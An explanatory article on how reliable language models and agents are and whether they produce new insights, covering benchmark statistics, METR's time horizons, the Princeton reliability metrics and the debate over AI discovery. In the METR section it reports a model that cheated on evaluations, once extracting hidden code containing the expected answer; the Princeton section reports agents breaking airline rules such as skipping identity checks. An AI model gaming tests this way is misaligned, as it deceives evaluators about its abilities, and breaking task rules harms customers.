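# How reliable language models are, and whether they can produce new insights

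## What do reliability and new insight mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it first on a very large amount of text, and then on tasks such as answering questions, solving mathematical problems and writing code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers compare models mainly on tests with known answers, and the leading models now score near the top of most of them. These scores don't establish whether a model is reliable, meaning that a user can depend on it every time and not only on average, or whether it can produce new insight, meaning that it can find out something that nobody knew.

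### Models, agents and benchmarks

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. The same question can therefore get different answers on different attempts. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes one answer is right and the other is wrong, which is a reliability problem.

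The *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys the evidence with guidance from over 100 independent experts. It covers language models as part of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes models as the engine of a system, which combines one or more of them with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. People always use a model as part of a system, and the same model can perform well in one system and badly in another.

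An agent is a language model that acts in steps with tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. If someone asks how to reconcile two sets of accounts, an ordinary chatbot gives instructions, whereas an agent opens the files, writes a script to compare them, reads the error message if the script fails and tries again. The *Singapore Consensus* definition adds that an agent works with little to no human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that no definition is generally accepted, and builds on a proposal that treats agency as a matter of degree, with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

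Reliability is a pressing concern for agents because they work in many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a 20-step job correctly about 82% of the time, and a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this because they repair some of their mistakes, but an error rate that hardly matters in conversation can still ruin a long piece of work.

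A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A model's accuracy is the average share of tasks it gets right. Strictly, this figure describes only how the model did on those tasks in that test, and applying it more widely requires a further inference. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses the results of 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks to show how evaluators can state the uncertainty in a score. It separates accuracy on the benchmark itself from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger pool of similar questions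 that the benchmark represents. As the lab Future Ethics stresses in its summary, anyone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know the accuracy on the larger pool. If the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond are treated as a random sample from such a pool, a score of 90 per cent has a margin of about four percentage points either way.

### Possible, dependable, new

People often confuse three claims about a model, each of which needs different evidence: that it can do something, that it does it reliably, and that it has done something nobody had done before. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Showing that it does the task reliably requires counting both successes and failures over many attempts. Whether a result is new depends on what people already knew, so examining the model alone cannot establish it.

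A model's accuracy score does not distinguish what it can sometimes do from what it does reliably. Suppose two models both score 80 per cent on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A solves the same 80 tasks on every run and never solves the other 20, while Model B has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task on every run. Over five runs, B solves only about 33 tasks every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but it will very probably solve each of the 100 at least once. A firm that wants to hand over routine work should prefer A, because its staff can learn which tasks to keep for themselves, but a mathematician who can test answers quickly may well prefer B.

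Besides giving consistent results when a task is repeated, a reliable system withstands disturbances, such as a reworded instruction or a tool that stops responding. It also fails predictably, and its failures stay small. If one agent books the wrong meeting room one time in fifty and another deletes the calendar just as often, they have the same accuracy, but the first is a nuisance and the second is unusable.

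Reliability has little to do with novelty. A pocket calculator is reliable but produces no new insights. A model that gives one correct new proof in a thousand attempts has produced something new, even though it is unreliable.

### The argument over insight

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure in it. Amodei attributed the lack of discoveries mainly to a lack of skill. He said the models knew enough, particularly in biology, where knowing many facts matters a lot, but were not yet good enough at putting the facts together. He admitted that he had no real answer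 for why such a large advantage in knowledge had not already led to discoveries.

In 2025 the question became a public argument. In February the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it under the title *Dwarkesh's Question* and reported that Patel had heard no good answers. In March Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in an essay covered by Slashdot that models only fill in the blanks between existing facts, which Wolf called "manifold filling", while a breakthrough requires questioning the facts. In April, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel put the question to the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, this time with a concrete example. Someone had noticed that magnesium deficiency has an effect on the brain that resembles a migraine, and had come up with magnesium supplements as a treatment.

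Alexander replied that people miss such links as well. Few English speakers notice that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share an old root to do with luck until they read it in an etymological dictionary. A connection is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but hard to find, because a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Patel objected, citing David Anthony, who inferred from the shared words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse" that the languages of India and Europe go back to a common group of speakers. Genetic evidence supported this a decade later. Alexander answered that Anthony had spent years on the problem, with good instincts about where to look, rather than simply surveying everything in memory.

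Kokotajlo had a simpler explanation, that nobody had trained the models to do this. Learning to predict text does little to train a program to connect distant facts. The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suspected a different cause. A model stops learning when its training ends and does nothing between requests, whereas people keep thinking about ideas even at rest. Gwern suggested a program that would pick two concepts at random, have one model look for a link between them and another judge the result, and store the few links worth keeping. Since almost no pairs yield a useful link, Gwern guessed that this might make running a model up to 20 times as expensive.

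These explanations all assume that language models have produced no new insights. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, was less sure. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, had written that language models had made "precisely zero" novel connections or insights in any area of science, and Demski asked readers of the online forum LessWrong for counterexamples. He offered one he had heard secondhand, which, if true, would make the number small but not zero. A chemist who could not get a step in a synthesis to work had asked a language model, which gave a plausible account of the problem and suggested a change to the set-up that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had taken it from the internet, but the chemist could not find it there, even knowing what to search for.

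Readers suggested further cases, and each met an objection. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had praised a model's ideas for cancer therapy, but nobody could say whether they worked. A Google system had given the microbiologist José Penadés and his team five hypotheses, one of which matched a result the team had not yet published. A sceptic then found that the team had published a related finding and had given it to the system. FunSearch, a program from Google DeepMind, had used a language model to write millions of small programs, a few of which built a mathematical object that people had been looking for. The objection was that the model was only one part of a larger search. Wyeth said that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the occasion.

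One commenter thought the important question was whether a model could produce insights on its own, and recognise them as insights, at least as often as human scientists do. Finding one example would not settle this, because some model had surely produced an insight by chance. The commenter believed that models could not meet this standard, since otherwise scientists would already have changed how they worked. Demski agreed that this was a more sensible central question, but pointed out that Wyeth's claim was about whether a model had ever produced an insight.

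The commenter's version is the better question, in large part because it requires the model to recognise insights. If a model offers a hundred ideas and only one is good, the person who has to find it is still doing a large share of the science. The size of that share depends on how much work it takes to check each idea. A computer can test a thousand candidate proofs overnight, so one success in a thousand may be enough, but a biologist who needs months in the laboratory for each idea cannot use a source with the same success rate.

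Also in 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from the company's new models. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a commentary published that June by the research organisation RAND, explained why such a claim would be worth testing but hard to settle. Scientific discovery is, in principle, a better test than exams, where models may have seen the questions before, or art, whose merit is a matter of taste. A new prediction cannot come straight out of the training data, and an experiment can confirm it. In practice, however, "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy terms. Anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining a few known facts together, and researchers disagree about which results are interesting. The commentary predicted that for several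 years some experts would call a model's contribution groundbreaking and others would call it obvious.

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The QMA Singularity* how OpenAI's GPT-5 had suggested a function that he and a colleague needed for a proof. People argued online over how trivial the suggestion was. Aaronson agreed that it "should have" been obvious to the two of them, but argued that a tool that fills in such steps still speeds up discovery.

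AI results in mathematics in 2026, including a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in geometry, settled whether models can produce new insights at all. In June, in the *Grant Sanderson* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel conceded that this was the kind of discovery the original question had asked for. The results did not establish how often models produce such discoveries, or out of how many attempts.

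### Why neither is easy to measure

A rate is hard to measure because someone has to run the same task many times, decide which changes of wording or circumstance belong in a fair test, and pay for all the runs. The methods are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for public comment from early 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, issued a best-practice guide that excludes tests of agents because they raise additional questions, including agent reliability. The meaning of "reliability" is also provisional. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) presents its account of reliability as a working basis for measurement, not a formal definition.

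Insight poses a different problem, because benchmarks test for answers that somebody already knows, and those are not discoveries. One alternative is to count discoveries after they are made. The evaluation group METR does this in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which defines "discovery" as any advance in public knowledge, including a rewritten algorithm that runs more efficiently. This broad definition makes discoveries easier to count, but it includes minor improvements, and most people who ask whether models can discover things mean something more significant.

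Judging the weight of an idea can take a very long time. In the June conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, Patel cited Évariste Galois, whose work on equations in the early nineteenth century led to group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry. The academy of the day rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow, and by Sanderson's account about a hundred years passed before mathematicians agreed that the thinking behind them was good. Nobody could have scored the idea when Galois submitted it. Patel also argued that a benchmark and a training task are much the same thing, so with current methods developers cannot easily train a model to have the kinds of insight that nobody can score.

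## Why is reliability harder to measure than accuracy?

Accuracy is an average, and a few hundred tasks are enough to estimate it fairly well. Reliability also depends on how failures are spread across tasks and attempts. Users who need near-perfect performance also care about failures too rare to appear in most tests.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers describe repeated attempts with two figures. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

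pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Researchers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average them across the benchmark. Both equal accuracy when k is 1, and the gap between them widens as k grows. Pass@k is more relevant to a user who can check the answers, while pass^k is more relevant to one who will act on any answer without checking it.

The two models compared earlier both have 80% accuracy. The one that always solves the same tasks has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 80%, while the one with an 80% chance on every task has a pass@5 above 99.9% and a pass^5 of 33%. These are the extreme cases, so any agent with 80% accuracy has a pass^5 between 33% and 80%, and the accuracy score alone doesn't show where in that range it falls.

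Real agents fall in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each task in that last group half the time, its accuracy across all three groups was 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same accuracy but a pass^5 of only 3%.

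Estimating pass^k also takes more data. An unbiased estimate needs at least k attempts at every task, whereas a rough accuracy score needs one. Raising the measured success rate on a task to the power k overstates the result when there are few attempts. For example, if an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, this method estimates pass^5 as 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five attempts in which all five succeeded, which is six of 56, or 11%.

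### Counting rare failures

An agent that completes n independent runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero, because a fallible agent can get lucky. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 such runs, and each additional nine takes ten times as many.

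The requirement is even harder to meet in practice, because a single failure raises the number of runs needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average only just meets the standard, and it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have about a three-in-four chance, it would have to fail only once in 10,000 runs on average.

By comparison, GPQA Diamond, the science test described earlier, has 198 questions, which is enough to compare most models. But a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. At a 1.5% failure rate, a firm's agent that processes 1,000 payments a day would get about 15 of them wrong every day.

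Long tasks are expensive to run repeatedly. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these take a day, but fixing broken infrastructure, repairing tasks and reviewing suspicious runs by hand usually extend the process to at least one to two weeks. If all 1,000 runs were independent and every one succeeded, they would show a reliability of at least 99.7%. Six attempts are too few to establish much about any single task, because an agent with a true success rate of 61% will succeed on all six about one time in twenty.

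### Flaws in the test itself

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but runs on related tasks are not. An agent that misunderstands a file format will probably fail every task that uses it, and one that understands the format will probably pass them all. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each related group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 runs carry about as much information as 545 independent ones. If none of the 3,000 runs failed, that would then rule out failure rates above 0.55%, rather than above 0.1%.

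METR's task set is effectively smaller than its task count because many of the tasks are similar. In a March post on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) described about 230 tasks grouped into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own, rather than 16 times. To calculate the margin of error, it randomly samples families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks.

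Wrong answer keys limit the reliability a test can measure. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong key or impossible instructions, a perfect agent scores 98%, and more runs won't help. Even if only 1% of the tasks are faulty, very good agents are hard to tell apart, since one that fails once in 1,000 runs would score 98.90% and one that fails once in 10,000 would score 98.99%. A scoring program can also make the opposite error and accept bad work, which hides a failure. Reviewers can find correct answers that were marked wrong by checking the failures, which are few, but to find bad work that was accepted they have to read the successes as well.

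The last difficulty is that users' requests may differ from those in the test. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 10% of unusual ones. On a test where one request in ten is unusual, it fails about 1.1% of the time. For a user whose requests are half unusual, it fails about 5% of the time. Adding thousands more test tasks in the same proportions would give a more precise estimate of the 1.1% rate, but the agent would still fail this user about 5% of the time.

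Model performance can vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that models could handle tasks of about the same length in mathematics as in software. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, they could only handle tasks 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Test developers also choose tasks based on what they expect models to be able to do. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years, and it concedes that this may bias the selection.

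### METR's time horizon

An overall average also hides that agents fail more often as tasks get longer. METR therefore reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

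METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length. The agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

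p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. These values also give the horizon for any other success rate, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

METR uses the 50% horizon as its main figure because it is the easiest to estimate, since tasks near that point produce plenty of both passes and fails. It also reports an 80% horizon because few people would hand work to a model that fails half the time. It does not publish a 99% horizon. METR estimated in January that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, the number required by the rule of three, and that far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were faulty, the best possible score would be 98%, and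 every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Even the 80% figure is an estimate from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. METR demonstrated the problem by changing the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better performance, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by becoming too flat everywhere.

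In March 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it finished about half of the tasks that take a person that long. METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

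By then, the models had become too capable for METR's earlier task set to measure well. METR noted in March that no task in the set takes people more than 30 hours, and since May 2026 it has warned that the set's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. But the update's full title still describes the models' capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

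Near the top of the old range, the result could depend on a handful of tasks. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the model's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all the drop came from a few tasks about improving machine-learning programs, which seem to suit this model particularly well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

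Scoring decisions can matter even more than the choice of tasks. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does. The estimate rose to 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

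The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that four in five times from a single professional attempt fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that four in five researcher estimates fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this could cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

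These problems affect the trend less than they affect any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. METR's data are therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly, but poor evidence of how long a task a particular user can safely hand over.

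The tasks also differ from most real work. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares them to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios may be imprecise, but a gap this large is hard to explain by noise alone.

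### From 50% to 99%

Since nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon directly, people have tried to calculate it from the 50% figure. The simplest method comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

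p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested a reason for this pattern. If a long task is a chain of smaller steps, and one failed step ruins the whole task because the agent rarely recovers from its mistakes, the agent will fail at a steady rate.

Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of only 9 minutes. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 3.6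 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

The constant-rate model predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR's measurements show a larger gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR began, the horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the usual ratio at roughly five. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gives 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about ten.

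Part of that last ratio comes from the overly flat curve. METR also fitted other curves to the Opus 4.6 data and corrected for noise in the task lengths. The one that best predicted results on unseen task families gives every model the same steepness. Its two horizons are 7 hours 51 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. The other curves that produced both horizons gave ratios between five and six. All these ratios are well above 3.1, so agents fail on fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizon.

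Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption directly. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ equals 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer the agent works. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37, so someone who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

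Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. They do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The shortfall on shorter tasks is bad news for anyone who needs high reliability, because the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are all far shorter than its 50% horizon.

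The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The Weibull column uses a κ of 0.6, close to the value Ord found for most models. The last column uses the type of curve METR uses, with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
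| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |

METR's data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, with METR's slightly ahead overall. The two curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success, where most of the data lie. At 99%, Ord reports that the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that horizons at 99%, the reliability much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

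Human time may also be the wrong scale for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to determine how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This small change in difficulty also fits badly with a constant failure rate, under which a 30-minute task carries 15 times the risk of a two-minute one.

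Even the finding that the risk of failure falls during a task has two possible explanations. Agents may become less likely to fail as they go, perhaps because they have understood the problem. Or the task set may mix easy and hard tasks of the same length, so that the hard ones produce most of the early failures and the combined curve flattens out even if the failure rate on each task is constant. Ord raised this second possibility in the original paper, and the GPT-5 results make it plausible, since that agent always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third.

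The explanation matters to users, because they can pick out safe tasks to hand over only if the tasks really differ in difficulty. A reanalysis that allows for such differences, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Most of the alternative curves METR tried gave longer 80% horizons, in some cases twice as long. So analysts using much the same data disagree even about whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short.

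More tests on easy tasks would help, because the curves differ most where agents almost always succeed. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally unrelated. Hamilton also warned that failures on short tasks may not resemble failures on long ones.

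## How steady are agents when a task is repeated, reworded or disrupted?

METR gives an agent the same instructions and the same working tools on every attempt. In ordinary use, people phrase the same request in different ways, and the services an agent relies on sometimes time out or change their data format. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents under these conditions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They concluded that over two years agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

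### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton team argued that this definition does not yet suit agents, because nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, and people disagree about what counts as a failure, as they might when an agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule. The team instead chose four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and similar industries.

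They are the four qualities of a reliable system listed earlier, which the team calls consistency, robustness (withstanding disturbance), predictability and safety (keeping failures small). US aviation rules require the software that keeps an aircraft flying to behave consistently, and manufacturers test the robustness of aircraft sensors in extreme heat, cold and vibration. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong to make failures predictable. Aviation's safety target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

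### The twelve metrics

The team turned these dimensions into twelve metrics, all running from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. The simplest is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. Of the two agents with 80% accuracy described earlier, the one that always solves the same tasks scores 1, and the one with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. The 0.36 assumes a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average, because luck makes some tasks look steadier than they are.

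Three more metrics measure how consistently the agent works across runs. The first measures whether it uses the same mix of actions, and the second whether it takes them in the same order. The third, resource consistency, falls as cost and running time vary more.

Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under a disruption divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. It is calculated separately for faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.9.

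Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence, c, in each answer. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, the team sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size

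Discrimination is the ability of confidence ratings to separate successes from failures. The metric takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the success had the higher confidence. Random ratings give about 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the team's version is:

Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

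An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Its Brier score is 0.16, or 0.84 if the score is subtracted from one so that higher is better.

The last two metrics are the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, and how little harm its violations do. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because averaging would hide rare disasters.

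### How the team ran the tests

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90% right. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

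The protocol requires five runs of each task. Where a model allowed it, the team set it to always choose the most likely next piece of text, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and server load. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer this setting.

To test rewording, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. One question about Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" To test disruption, the software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls at a rate of 20%. In another test, the software changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for violations,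 such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

### What the team found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, shows that the 15 agents' average accuracy over both benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares some older and newer models, using figures from Princeton's pages on Google's models and GAIA, and from the separate pages for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

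| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
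| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and GPT-5.5, one of the newest models, was near the bottom. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a problem in more ways. An agent can also be consistent because it fails every time. The least accurate agent on GAIA got 13% of the answers right, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest.

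Rewording tasks reduced accuracy more than breaking tools did. Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but the agent most sensitive to rewording lost a third of its accuracy on GAIA. Rewording generally did less harm on τ-bench. The team suggests this is because an airline's booking tools leave only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, while on an open question it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

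Calibration clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve everywhere. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence is closer to its actual success rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro's is. But given one right answer and one wrong one, it assigns higher confidence to the right one only 57% of the time, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model's ratings would therefore be more useful to someone who wanted to check only the doubtful answers. On τ-bench, OpenAI's models improved on this measure from 57% to 72%.

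Newer models also broke fewer rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro violated at least one constraint in 12% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 3%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, though 26 tasks are far too few to estimate how often they occur.

### The 24 faulty airline tasks

Cuadron and colleagues found the errors in τ-bench in 2025. According to Princeton's description of the cleaned benchmark, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight when this was not allowed. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

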